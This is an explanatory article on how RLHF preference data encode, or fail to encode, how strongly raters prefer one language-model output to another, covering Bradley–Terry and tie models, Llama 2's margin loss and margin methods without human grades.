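# Measuring how strongly human raters prefer one AI output to another

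## What a comparison records and what it leaves out

Preference strength is how much better a person considers one thing than another. Measuring it matters in training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train these models partly on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a human rater reads a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and adjust the model towards the kind of output that raters pick. Each choice records which output the rater preferred, but usually not by how much. Such data are ordinal, meaning they give only an order. Cardinal data would also show how large the differences are.

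### From choices to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number as the output's score. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into the score. The language model then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

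Raters never supply a score, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write Δ for the reward gap, the score of the first output minus the score of the second. The model assumes that

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. For training, take Δ as the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss for that comparison, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

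$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the winner leads by 3, and 3.05 when the winner trails by 3. Pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order therefore dominate the training, and pairs that it already separates widely have little effect. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences.

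*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO defines an output's reward as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the output's current probability and its probability when training began. It then applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the difference between the two outputs' rewards.

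### How frequency becomes size

Nothing in the loss refers to how much better the winner was. Size gets in by way of frequency. Suppose that many raters judge the same pair and that a share p of them choose the first output. The gap that fits those choices best is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which comes to 1.1 for a share of 75%, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives assumptions under which a share of votes measures a difference in value. Every output has one true value for a given prompt. Each rater perceives each output's value plus a personal bias, and picks whichever output looks better. Across raters, the difference between the biases for the two outputs follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one. The share of raters who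 choose the first output is then exactly σ(Δ). The gap Δ is therefore a difference in value measured relative to the spread of the raters' biases, which has to be the same for every prompt and every pair.

The size of the gap we infer between two outputs also depends on the noise distribution we assume, even if we know exactly how often raters prefer one to the other. If the biases follow a normal distribution, as in the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model, a 99% share implies a gap 3.4 times as large as a 75% share does. Under Bradley–Terry, it is 4.2 times as large.

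The assumption of equal spread is more troublesome, as an example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows. In one pair, the outputs differ only by an obvious spelling error. In another, one output gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Suppose raters choose the better output 99% of the time in both pairs. The Bradley–Terry gap is then log(0.99/0.01) = log 99, or about 4.6, for each pair, so a reward model that fits these frequencies perfectly will penalize the spelling error as much as the dangerous advice.

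How often raters prefer one output to another depends only on the ratio of the difference in value to the spread of the raters' biases. Hardly anyone has a reason to favour the misspelt version, so the spread for that pair is tiny, and even a tiny difference in value is large relative to it. Raters may vary much more in how they judge the medical answers, but the difference in value there is enormous, so the two pairs can produce similar frequencies.

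The ranking can even come out backwards. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a rater's choice as an attention-filtered measurement of the value the rater would assign after taking in everything relevant. If the medical error is a wrong dose deep in a paragraph, and 60% of raters notice it while the rest choose at random, then 80% choose the safe answer. The gap is then 1.4, less than a third of the gap for the spelling slip.

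### One judgment per pair

All of this assumes that many raters judge each pair, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that real preference datasets typically hold only one comparison per pair. Sun and colleagues contrast such datasets with public chatbot arenas, where people vote between the answers of competing models. One arena had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. A reward model's training data often contain N outputs and only N/2 comparisons, so each output appears once. The theoretical minimum number of random comparisons needed to estimate N separate scores grows as N log N, which is far more than N/2.

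With one judgment, the observed share is 100% and the formula gives no finite answer. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses an idealised case in which no output appears in more than one pair and every output has its own free parameter. In that case, every solution that minimises the DPO loss pushes every gap to infinity, so the spelling slip and the medical error would again have the same gap.

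Actual reward models mostly avoid this because they have no free parameter for each output. They compute scores from features of the text, using one set of weights that has to fit all the comparisons. If outputs with spelling slips lose 80% of their comparisons against otherwise similar outputs, the best-fitting penalty for a slip is about 1.4, even though no rater judged any of those pairs twice. The preference strength that a reward model assigns to a pair is thus a kind of average over similar pairs, and the network's training determines which pairs count as similar. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz et al., 2025) describes standard RLHF as relying entirely on generalisation between comparisons for information about strength.

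Generalisation of this kind can distinguish faults that usually make an output lose from faults that make it lose only slightly more often than not. But it still measures only how often outputs with a given fault lose, so a type of fault that nearly always makes an output lose gets a large penalty whether it is serious or trivial.

Some datasets include several judgments per pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of them: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. A handful of judgments helps to tell contested pairs from clear ones but does little to tell clear pairs apart. If 99% of all raters would prefer one output, a panel of four will be unanimous 96% of the time, and a panel of a hundred will be unanimous 37% of the time.

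### Value, confidence and agreement

Some of the confusion arises because people use "strength" for at least three quantities. The first is preference strength proper, the difference in value, meaning how much better the rater thinks one output is than the other. The second is the rater's confidence that the preferred output is better. The third is agreement, the share of raters who make the same choice. The Bradley–Terry model computes a number from agreement, and developers then use that number as if it were a difference in value.

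The outputs in the spelling example differ little in value, but raters are confident about which is better and nearly all agree. Two drug doses may differ enormously in value, but lay raters who cannot check them have little confidence and split almost evenly. Raters might also compare a bland output with a joke about religion that half of them find delightful and half find offensive. Each rater has a strong preference and no doubt about it, yet agreement is 50% and the fitted gap is zero, the same as for two outputs that differ by a comma.

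Some choices may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of labels: those that reflect stable preferences, those that reflect weak preferences partly created by the context of the question, and those that raters produce with no underlying preference. A forced choice between two outputs looks the same in all three cases.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test of whether stated strength predicts agreement between raters. It used HelpSteer3, whose raters state a strength of 1, 2 or 3 in favour of one output. The test held back one rater's judgment of a pair and kept the pair only if at least two other raters had judged it and all of them agreed on the winner. The held-back rater was 3.65 percentage points more likely to side with the others when their judgments were stronger (95%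 confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32). Stated strength therefore carries some information about agreement, but not a great deal. The result doesn't support treating a 2 as twice a 1, or converting either into a probability of being right.

### Levels of measurement

Whether a rating of 2 can mean twice as strong a preference as a rating of 1 depends on the type of scale. The usual terms for types of scale come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be transformed and still serve every purpose they did before.

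An ordinal scale records only order, so its numbers can be replaced by any others that preserve that order. The standard example is the hardness scale for minerals, which ranks them from 1 to 10. The squares of those numbers would rank them just as well. An interval scale can be changed only by multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant, x′ = ax + b, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Equal intervals stay equal, but the zero point is a convention, so 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero and can be changed only by multiplying by a positive constant, x′ = ax, so it is meaningful to say that one length is twice another.

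If three outputs are worth 1, 2 and 3 to a rater, squaring those values gives 1, 4 and 9, which keeps the order but turns two equal steps into steps of 3 and 5. Doubling the original values and adding ten gives 12, 14 and 16, which keeps the steps equal. A theory of preference strength depends on the relative sizes of the steps, so it needs at least an interval scale. A single choice provides only ordinal information. Asking raters how strongly they prefer an output does not automatically fix this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that, on a 1-to-7 scale of agreement, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7.

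Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions predict exactly the same choices if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Each prompt therefore has its own arbitrary zero, so a score of 3 on a cooking question can't be meaningfully compared with a score of 2 on a legal one. The arbitrary amount cancels in the gap between the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt, and this gap has a natural zero, where raters are equally likely to choose either output. Gaps would form a ratio scale if their unit were the same for every pair, but the unit is the spread of the raters' biases, which differs between the spelling slip and the medical advice.

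### Who needs the sizes

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank outputs correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same best output. This is correct for choosing among several outputs to one prompt, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap in reward. In the solution that Rafailov and colleagues derive, training multiplies the odds of producing the first output instead of the second by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the first output's reward minus the second's and β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at 1, a gap of 4.6 multiplies the odds by about 99, whether the gap comes from a difference in spelling or in medical content.

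The sizes matter more once gains on one prompt come at the expense of another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the overall loss fell. Their illustration has one model that averts a medical error, a gain of 100, and a rival that wins on two other prompts by 0.2 each. Counting wins favours the rival by two to one. (They also prove that no algorithm with only ordinal comparisons can always find the most preferred model.)

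The same need arises within a single decision when the outcome is uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good and occasionally catastrophic. If the mediocre result has a value of 0, the good one 1, and the catastrophe −c, and the catastrophe has a probability of 5%, then the risky action has the higher expected value only if c is below 19. A rater who ranks good above mediocre above catastrophic gives the same ranking for every positive value of c, so the ranking can't determine which action is better.

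Strength also matters when weighing different people's preferences against each other, because with simple vote counting, a majority with a mild preference can override a minority that cares much more.

Decisions under risk require only an interval scale for one person, because multiplying all of that person's values by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, changes no decision. Trading off prompts requires a unit that stays the same across prompts. Weighing one person's preferences against another's requires interpersonal comparability, meaning that a difference of a given size represents the same amount of value for both people, and one person's choices cannot establish that.

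A method for measuring strength of preference therefore has to be reliable, so that the same rater would give the same strength again, and its results have to be comparable between prompts and between people. The results also have to be worth the raters' time, which could go into judging more pairs. Developers have so far mostly acted as if they are not. Lambert reports that even when raters supply degrees of preference, the most common practice is to reduce them to a winner and a loser before training.

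## Ties: letting raters say that two outputs are equally good

The smallest addition to a forced choice is to let raters call the two outputs a tie when they see no difference worth reporting. Ties carry some information about the strength of preference, since they should be most common where the gap is small. Developers have mostly not used them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that annotation guidelines typically exclude ties, and that the developers of Llama 3, Meta's family of language models, discarded pairs with similar outputs before running DPO.

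Chatbot arenas collect ties. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes a common shortcut: count each tie as half a win and half a loss, then fit the Bradley–Terry model as usual. Two older models instead give ties their own probability.

### Two models of a tie

Under Bradley–Terry, a rater picks the first output when the perceived difference, Δ plus logistic noise, is above zero. In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold α. The rater now picks the first output only if the perceived difference is above α, picks the second only if it is below −α, and otherwise declares a tie. The chance that Δ plus the noise exceeds α is σ(Δ − α), so

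$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma(\Delta-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{second}) = \sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = 1-\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)-\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)$$

When α is 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model. When α is 0.5, two equally good outputs each win 38% of the time and tie 24% of the time. If the gap between them is 2, they tie only 11% of the time.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The three outcomes then have probabilities in the proportions

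$$\text{first} : \text{second} : \text{tie} \;=\; e^{\Delta/2} : e^{-\Delta/2} : \delta$$

where δ sets how common ties are. Equally good outputs tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), so a δ of 0.65 matches the 24% above. The two models then diverge as the gap grows:

| Gap Δ | Ties under Rao–Kupper (α = 0.5) | Ties under Davidson (δ = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 20% | 22% |
| 2 | 11% | 17% |
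| 4 | 2% | 8% |

The two models also make different predictions about raters who do choose. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Davidson's model satisfies this axiom, but Rao and Kupper's does not. At a gap of 2, Bradley–Terry odds are e², or 7.4 to 1. Excluding ties, the odds are also 7.4 to 1 under Davidson, but they rise to 10.8 to 1 under Rao–Kupper because the threshold removes the close calls, where the weaker output is most likely to win. A developer who discards ties and fits Bradley–Terry to the rest would estimate the gap as 2 if Davidson's model is right, but as 2.4 if Rao and Kupper's is.

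Davidson's model gives some support to the shortcut of counting a tie as half a win. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, explain that fitting the model uses only each item's points (its wins plus half its ties) and the total number of ties. So if every pair of items is compared equally often, the fitted strengths rank the items in the same order as their points totals. But the shortcut changes the size of the gaps between strengths. With δ at 0.65, for example, a true gap of 2 gives the better output 81% of the points, which Bradley–Terry converts to a gap of 1.5.

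It is unclear which model fits real votes better. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted both to 1,374,996 human votes on 129 models from the website Chatbot Arena, 20.4% of them ties. The average loss per vote was 1.0095 for Rao–Kupper and 1.0100 for Davidson. Over that many votes, even this difference strongly favours Rao–Kupper, but the order reversed when each chatbot had its own tie parameter, so I wouldn't take the difference as evidence against Luce's axiom. The clearer result is that both original models missed the observed tie rates by more than 10%. A single threshold can't capture how often two chatbots tie, because that depends on which two they are.

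### What ties could add to a measure of strength

Ties could in principle distinguish the spelling slip from the dangerous medical advice, which forced choices cannot do. Suppose the slip lowers an output's value by 1 unit and the medical error lowers it by 100, and that, given the noise in their judgments, raters forced to choose pick the better output 99% of the time in both pairs. If raters can instead call a tie, and do so whenever they perceive a difference of less than 2 units, about 99% of judgments on the spelling pair become ties, compared with 0.2% on the medical pair.

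This works because the threshold provides a unit. Let s be the spread of the noise, a the log odds of a win for the first output (against the other two outcomes combined), and b the log odds of a win for the second. Then a = (Δ − α)/s and b = (−Δ − α)/s, and the spread cancels:

$$\frac{\Delta}{\alpha} = \frac{b-a}{a+b}$$

For the medical pair this comes to 50, the true gap divided by the threshold. The calculation requires many judgments per pair and assumes that α is the same amount of value everywhere, which the misfit in the arena data gives some reason to doubt. It also assumes that raters call a tie when a difference is too small to matter. Rao and Kupper instead meant a threshold of perception, below which a judge can't detect the difference. Raters who called ties only when they couldn't detect a difference would hardly ever tie on the spelling pair, because the error is obvious,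 and the two pairs would look alike again.

Leaving out the tie option may also distort the gaps. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, suppose that raters follow the Rao–Kupper model but have no tie option, and that they pick at random when they would have called a tie. The gap that Bradley–Terry then recovers is, in simplified form,

$$\hat\Delta = \log\frac{e^{\Delta}+c}{e^{-\Delta}+c}, \qquad c=\frac{e^{\alpha}+e^{-\alpha}}{2}$$

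This is always closer to zero than the true gap. With α at 1.6, the value that did best in their tests, a gap of 2 shrinks to 1.3 and a gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.28. Smaller gaps shrink proportionally more, so the ratios between gaps change too.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that raters who would have called a tie choose at random. If they instead follow whatever faint leaning they have, the first output wins with probability exactly σ(Δ), and there is no distortion to correct. Liu and colleagues did find that the correction helped on a dataset of human forced choices. A very small model's test accuracy rose from 53% to 60%, and a larger model beat its DPO counterpart in 56% or 54% of decided comparisons, depending on which language model judged. But the correction changes the loss on every pair, which could help for reasons unrelated to how raters handle ties.

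### Training on ties

When two equally good outputs are labeled as a winner and a loser, ordinary DPO pushes their rewards apart. If they are labeled as a tie, a loss based on either tie model pulls their rewards together, and its gradient is zero once the rewards are equal.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on data with simulated ties, choosing parameters so that equal outputs tie half the time. For Chinese-to-English translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst translations as a pair with a clear winner and the two closest in score as a tie, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For summaries of Reddit posts, they started from pairs in which humans had already picked a winner, trained a model with DPO, and then relabelled the pair with the smallest reward gap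 for each prompt as a tie.

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with one output in each pair labeled the winner, generally made the results worse. The tie models avoided most of that damage, but they didn't clearly beat ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs. In summarization, an automatic judge compared each system's summaries with 256 human-written ones. The best win rates were 71.5% for DPO on clear pairs, 71.5% for the Davidson version with ties and 68.0% for the Rao–Kupper version with ties. With 256 comparisons, a difference of three or four points could easily be chance. The more consistent benefit was that the tie versions drifted less from the starting model for the same quality.

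On held-out translations, with the weakest penalty for drift tested in this comparison, DPO trained only on clear pairs produced gaps on tied pairs that averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2. Its gaps on clear pairs were spread about as widely (12.0). A gap of 13 implies near-certainty about which translation is better, even though the two are nearly equivalent. Training with the Rao–Kupper loss cut the standard deviation to 1.3 on tied pairs and 4.3 on clear ones. Some of this reduction came from including close pairs in the training data, since ordinary DPO trained on the same data had a standard deviation of 4.8 on tied pairs. Training on ties can therefore keep a model's gaps small when two outputs are nearly equal, at least when "tie" means close in BLEURT score.

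Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, put the Rao–Kupper model into DPO with α at 0.5. Most of their ties were also simulated. They treated two outputs as tied when GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, gave them equal quality scores. Their one comparison on human votes, from Chatbot Arena, is the only one of these training experiments to use human ties. With ties making up 17% of the training data, their method picked the preferred output in 78.5% of test pairs, against 76.3% for DPO on the same data and 77.5% for DPO without the ties, so it gained one percentage point over discarding ties. With α at 0.5, a tie is never the most likely outcome, even at a gap of zero (that takes an α above 0.69), so accuracy measures only whether the method picks the right output and doesn't test whether the gaps have better sizes.

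Liu and colleagues had two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, label ties in the dataset of human forced choices. The advantage of their tie model over DPO grew with the share of tied pairs in training. But Llama labelled only 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs as ties (0.5%), and Qwen labelled 3,553 (2%). In the votes that Ameli and colleagues analysed, humans called ties about nine times as often as Qwen did. The humans and Qwen judged different pairs, but a difference that large suggests the simulated ties are a poor substitute for human ones. Liu and colleagues name the lack of human-labelled ties as their main limitation, and Chen and colleagues name the same gap in their own work.

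### What a tie means

Arena rating systems treat a draw as evidence that two chatbots are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this on three sets of human votes, about 160,000 in all, of which 30–40% were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the updates for draws improved the predictions of all four rating systems they tried by a relative 0.5% to 3.0%, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Bradley–Terry's accuracy on one dataset, for example, rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no real difference.

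Draws seemed to depend more on the question than on how close the two chatbots' ratings were. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 of the prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, and draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Draws were less common only among the tenth of votes with the widest rating differences, and the drop was slight.

This is decent evidence that a draw is a poor indicator of whether two chatbots are equally able, but it isn't evidence against using tie models to describe a single pair of outputs. Two chatbots with equal ratings may each win clearly on half the prompts and never draw, while a strong and a weak one will both name the capital of France correctly. Those two answers are about equally good, so the estimated gap between them should be near zero. Reward models score outputs, so the objection to arena ratings mostly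 doesn't apply to them.

The harder problem is that raters can call a tie for several reasons:

- **The outputs are equally good.** A gap of zero is correct.
- **Both outputs are bad.** A gap of zero is still correct, but the label hides the fact that neither output is acceptable. The tie losses treat such a pair exactly like one with two excellent outputs.
- **The rater sees a difference and doesn't care about it.** The gap is small, and this is the kind of tie that could separate spelling slips from medical errors.
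- **The rater can't tell.** The gap could be any size.

None of these experiments asked raters which reason applied, and the last reason can seriously distort the measured gap. For example, only 60% of raters notice the wrong dose, for which forced choices gave a gap of 1.4. With a tie option, 60% of votes go to the safe answer, 40% are ties and none go to the dangerous answer. With α at 0.5 and δ at 0.65, the best-fitting gap is 1.2 under Rao–Kupper and 1.9 under Davidson, both far below the 4.6 that forced choices gave for a spelling slip. The Rao–Kupper gap is lower than the forced-choice gap because the model treats the 40% of raters who missed the error as having found the two answers about equally good. A separate "can't tell" option would let developers leave those votes out.

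## Llama 2: four grades of preference turned into a margin

A tie option adds one grade to a forced choice. Some developers were collecting finer grades as early as 2020 but didn't train on them at first.

### Early grades

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's raters compared pairs of summaries on a 9-point scale. The scale measured how confident they were that one summary was better, not how strongly they preferred it. Because a given point might not mean the same thing for every rater, OpenAI's researchers found the confidence level above which each rater's choices should match the researchers' own 80% of the time. They used only labels above that level to decide which reward model was best. They trained the reward models only on which summary the rater chose, without the confidence ratings. Leaving the less confident labels out of the training data made the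 reward model less accurate, although those labels helped less than the confident ones did.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an interface in which raters could say how strongly they preferred one answer to another. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally.

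### The margin loss

In 2023 Meta put the grades into the loss. As Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, describe, each rater wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model and chose one. The rater then said whether the chosen answer was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The loss for each comparison was

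$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's and m is a margin that depends on the grade.

Suppose the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser. If the rater called the winner negligibly better, m is 0 and the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. The size of the gradient, which determines how hard training pushes the two scores apart, is 1 − σ(1), or 0.27. If the rater called the winner significantly better and m is 3, the loss is −log σ(−2), or 2.13, and the gradient is 0.88, more than three times as large. The reward model already ranks this pair correctly, but the loss and gradient are the same as for an ungraded pair ranked wrongly by 2 points. The gradient falls back to 0.27 only once the gap reaches 4 points.

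The margin can separate the spelling slip from the dangerous medical advice, which both had a Bradley–Terry gap of 4.6. If raters call the correctly spelled output negligibly better and the safe medical answer significantly better, the best-fitting gap stays at 4.6 for the spelling pair and rises to about 7.6 for the medical one. The raters' grades determine which preference is stronger, but the extra 3 points are the value the developer chose for m.

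The expression σ(Δ − m) is also the probability of a win in the Rao–Kupper model, with m in place of the threshold α. In the Rao–Kupper model, the observed mix of wins and ties determines α. The margin loss doesn't model the probability of the grades that the rater didn't choose, so a smaller m always means a smaller loss. Training would lower m without limit if it could adjust it, so the developer has to set m by hand.

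### What the margin gained

Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of margins on the helpfulness reward model. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which the rater's chosen answer got the higher score:

| Grade | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
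| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| All pairs | | | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The large margin raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and lowered it by 0.2 on the closest ones. Either margin raised overall accuracy by about half a point, a small effect reported without error bars. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch, so the test set had at most about 14,000 pairs and each overall accuracy has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The differences between models are probably somewhat more reliable than that, since all three were tested on the same pairs. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the clearest pairs matters most for improving the language model, which would make the gain more valuable than the average suggests.

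The comparison also lacks a control with the same margin on every pair, which would have shown whether the gain came from the grades or just from demanding larger gaps. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) included this control in a test of DPO using UltraFeedback, a dataset of outputs that language models had scored. A fixed margin of 1 left accuracy at 71.2%, the same as no margin, while margins equal to the difference in scores raised it to 71.9%. But when they trained on only 5,000 of the comparisons, both kinds of margin lowered accuracy by more than a point. So varying the margin with the strength of preference may improve accuracy slightly, but not reliably.

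The no-margin column is better evidence that the grades mean something. The model trained without a margin never used the grades, yet its accuracy rises from 54.5% on the closest pairs to 79.1% on the clearest. The column supports Meta's equal steps between grades less well. In log odds, the four accuracies are about 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.3, so the step from "better" to "significantly better" is about twice the step below it. This is only a rough check, because accuracy measures how predictable a choice is, not how much better the chosen answer was.

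### Why the shape of the scores matters

Touvron and colleagues also found that the margin pushed scores on the test set towards two extremes, and that the larger margin made the split sharper.

In Meta's early rounds of training, the language model wrote several answers to each prompt and Meta trained it on the one with the highest score, so only the ranking mattered. Later rounds added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that also uses the sizes of the scores. If scores form two clusters, moving an answer from the low cluster to the high one increases the reward much more than improving it within its cluster. The language model would then learn mostly to write answers that score in the high cluster.

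Meta standardised the scores to a fixed average and spread before PPO. That would cancel a uniform stretching of the scores but leave two clusters separate. Touvron and colleagues warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of scores and suggested future work on calibrating the rewards.

Adding a margin also changes how to interpret the gap between two scores. Anthropic had found that reward models trained on its helpfulness data without a margin were very well calibrated: when two scores differed by Δ, raters preferred the higher-scoring answer with a frequency of about σ(Δ). Anthropic relied on this to convert scores reached in reinforcement learning into how often people would prefer the new model. With a margin of 3, the medical pair's gap of 7.6 would imply that 99.95% of raters choose the safe answer, when only 99% do. A developer could accept this if the gap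 is meant to measure how much more valuable one answer is rather than how many raters prefer it, but then the gap can't also be used to predict how people will vote.

### Llama 3 drops the margin

Meta removed the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives "diminishing improvements after data scaling" as the only reason and includes no figures. Raters still chose among four grades, with "marginally better" now the lowest, but Meta used the grades as a filter, keeping only pairs marked "significantly better" or "better" for reward model training and DPO.

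This is weak evidence against grades in general. There are several reasons why a margin might have stopped helping in this particular system:

- After the filter, only the top two grades were left. The large margins for those grades were 3 and 2, so the margin would have said little about which preferences were stronger.
- With more comparisons, a reward model can learn from the choices alone which faults usually make an answer lose. Better accuracy on clear pairs, the margin's main benefit in Llama 2, then has less room to show.
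- Llama 3's reward model mostly had to rank. Meta used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, then trained the language model with DPO, which doesn't use the reward model's scores.

Filtering may not be a better use of the grades. OpenAI's experience with less confident labels suggests it isn't, as does a later experiment on the same summary data. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement between raters, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels and one chosen at random. The set with a spread of levels produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst.

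The choice of pairs also affected which qualities the reward model favored. On a separate set of news summaries, scores from the high-agreement model had a rank correlation of 0.72 with experts' ratings of factual consistency, but only 0.29 with their ratings of coherence. For the model trained on the spread, the figures were 0.22 and 0.53. Keeping only clear pairs may therefore make a reward model better at detecting some faults but worse at detecting others. However, agreement is not the same as strength of preference, and 2,000 comparisons is a tiny dataset next to Meta's. A developer with plenty of data loses less by discarding the close pairs.

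### Margins without human grades

Most preference datasets have no grades, so researchers have looked for other ways to set the margin. *APLOT* (2025), which adapts margins during training, objects that Llama 2's approach needs extra human annotation and that fixed margins may miss finer differences.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, shuffling the order of the data each time. They measured the strength of each preference as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, averaged across the ten models. In one comparison, a user asked for a singer's home address, and the gap between refusing and supplying an address was 9.16. In another, a user asked for help with a running routine, and the gap between two nearly identical follow-up questions was 0.003. For about a quarter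 of the training pairs, the average gap was negative, meaning that the models on average gave a higher score to the answer the rater had rejected.

To check these strengths, they had GPT-4 label the validation data. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative gaps. The average gap is therefore a good guide to whether a label is right, so it measures confidence. GPT-4's agreement can't show whether the gap also measures preference strength.

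Margins taken from the ten models may add no information about strength, because those models learned from the same choices as any other reward model. They also give the spelling slip a gap of about 4.6. Suppose their gaps fit the raters' choices perfectly, and a developer uses those gaps as margins for a new reward model. The new model fits best when its gap minus the margin, Δ − m, equals the log odds of the raters' choices. Since m already equals those log odds, every gap doubles. The spelling slip goes from about 4.6 to 9.2, and the hidden dose error goes from 1.4 to 2.8. The ratio between them stays the same, so the margins have added no information about strength.

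Adding these margins improved accuracy on validation data but didn't make reinforcement learning more stable. When Wang and colleagues ran PPO without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the language model drifted rapidly and erratically late in training, whether or not its reward model had a margin. The drift became steady only when they also flipped or softened the labels that seemed unreliable based on the ten models.

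In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) first had GPT-4 grade preferences on a four-level scale much like Meta's. Margins based on these grades raised accuracy on Anthropic's test set from 60.8% to 61.7%. They then tried a method without grades, which used the average gap in each batch of training pairs as the margin for every pair with a below-average gap. The other pairs got no margin. Averaged over six datasets, accuracy rose by 2.1 points for the smallest of five reward models (410 million parameters) and by 0.4 points for the largest (7 billion), but the gains didn't shrink steadily with size.

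This margin works in the opposite direction from Meta's, since it is larger for the pairs that the model considers closest. It still improved the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about as much as Meta's grades had improved the accuracy of Llama 2's reward model. The data and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a gain in accuracy from a margin isn't good evidence that the margin measured preference strength.

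Kaufmann and colleagues describe a related method, Ada-Pref, that multiplies by a scaling factor instead of subtracting a margin. It learns the factor for each pair during training, which allows small gaps for ambiguous preferences and larger ones for clear preferences. They consider it suited to datasets with no reliable signal of preference strength. Like the ten-model average, it uses only the information already in the choices.

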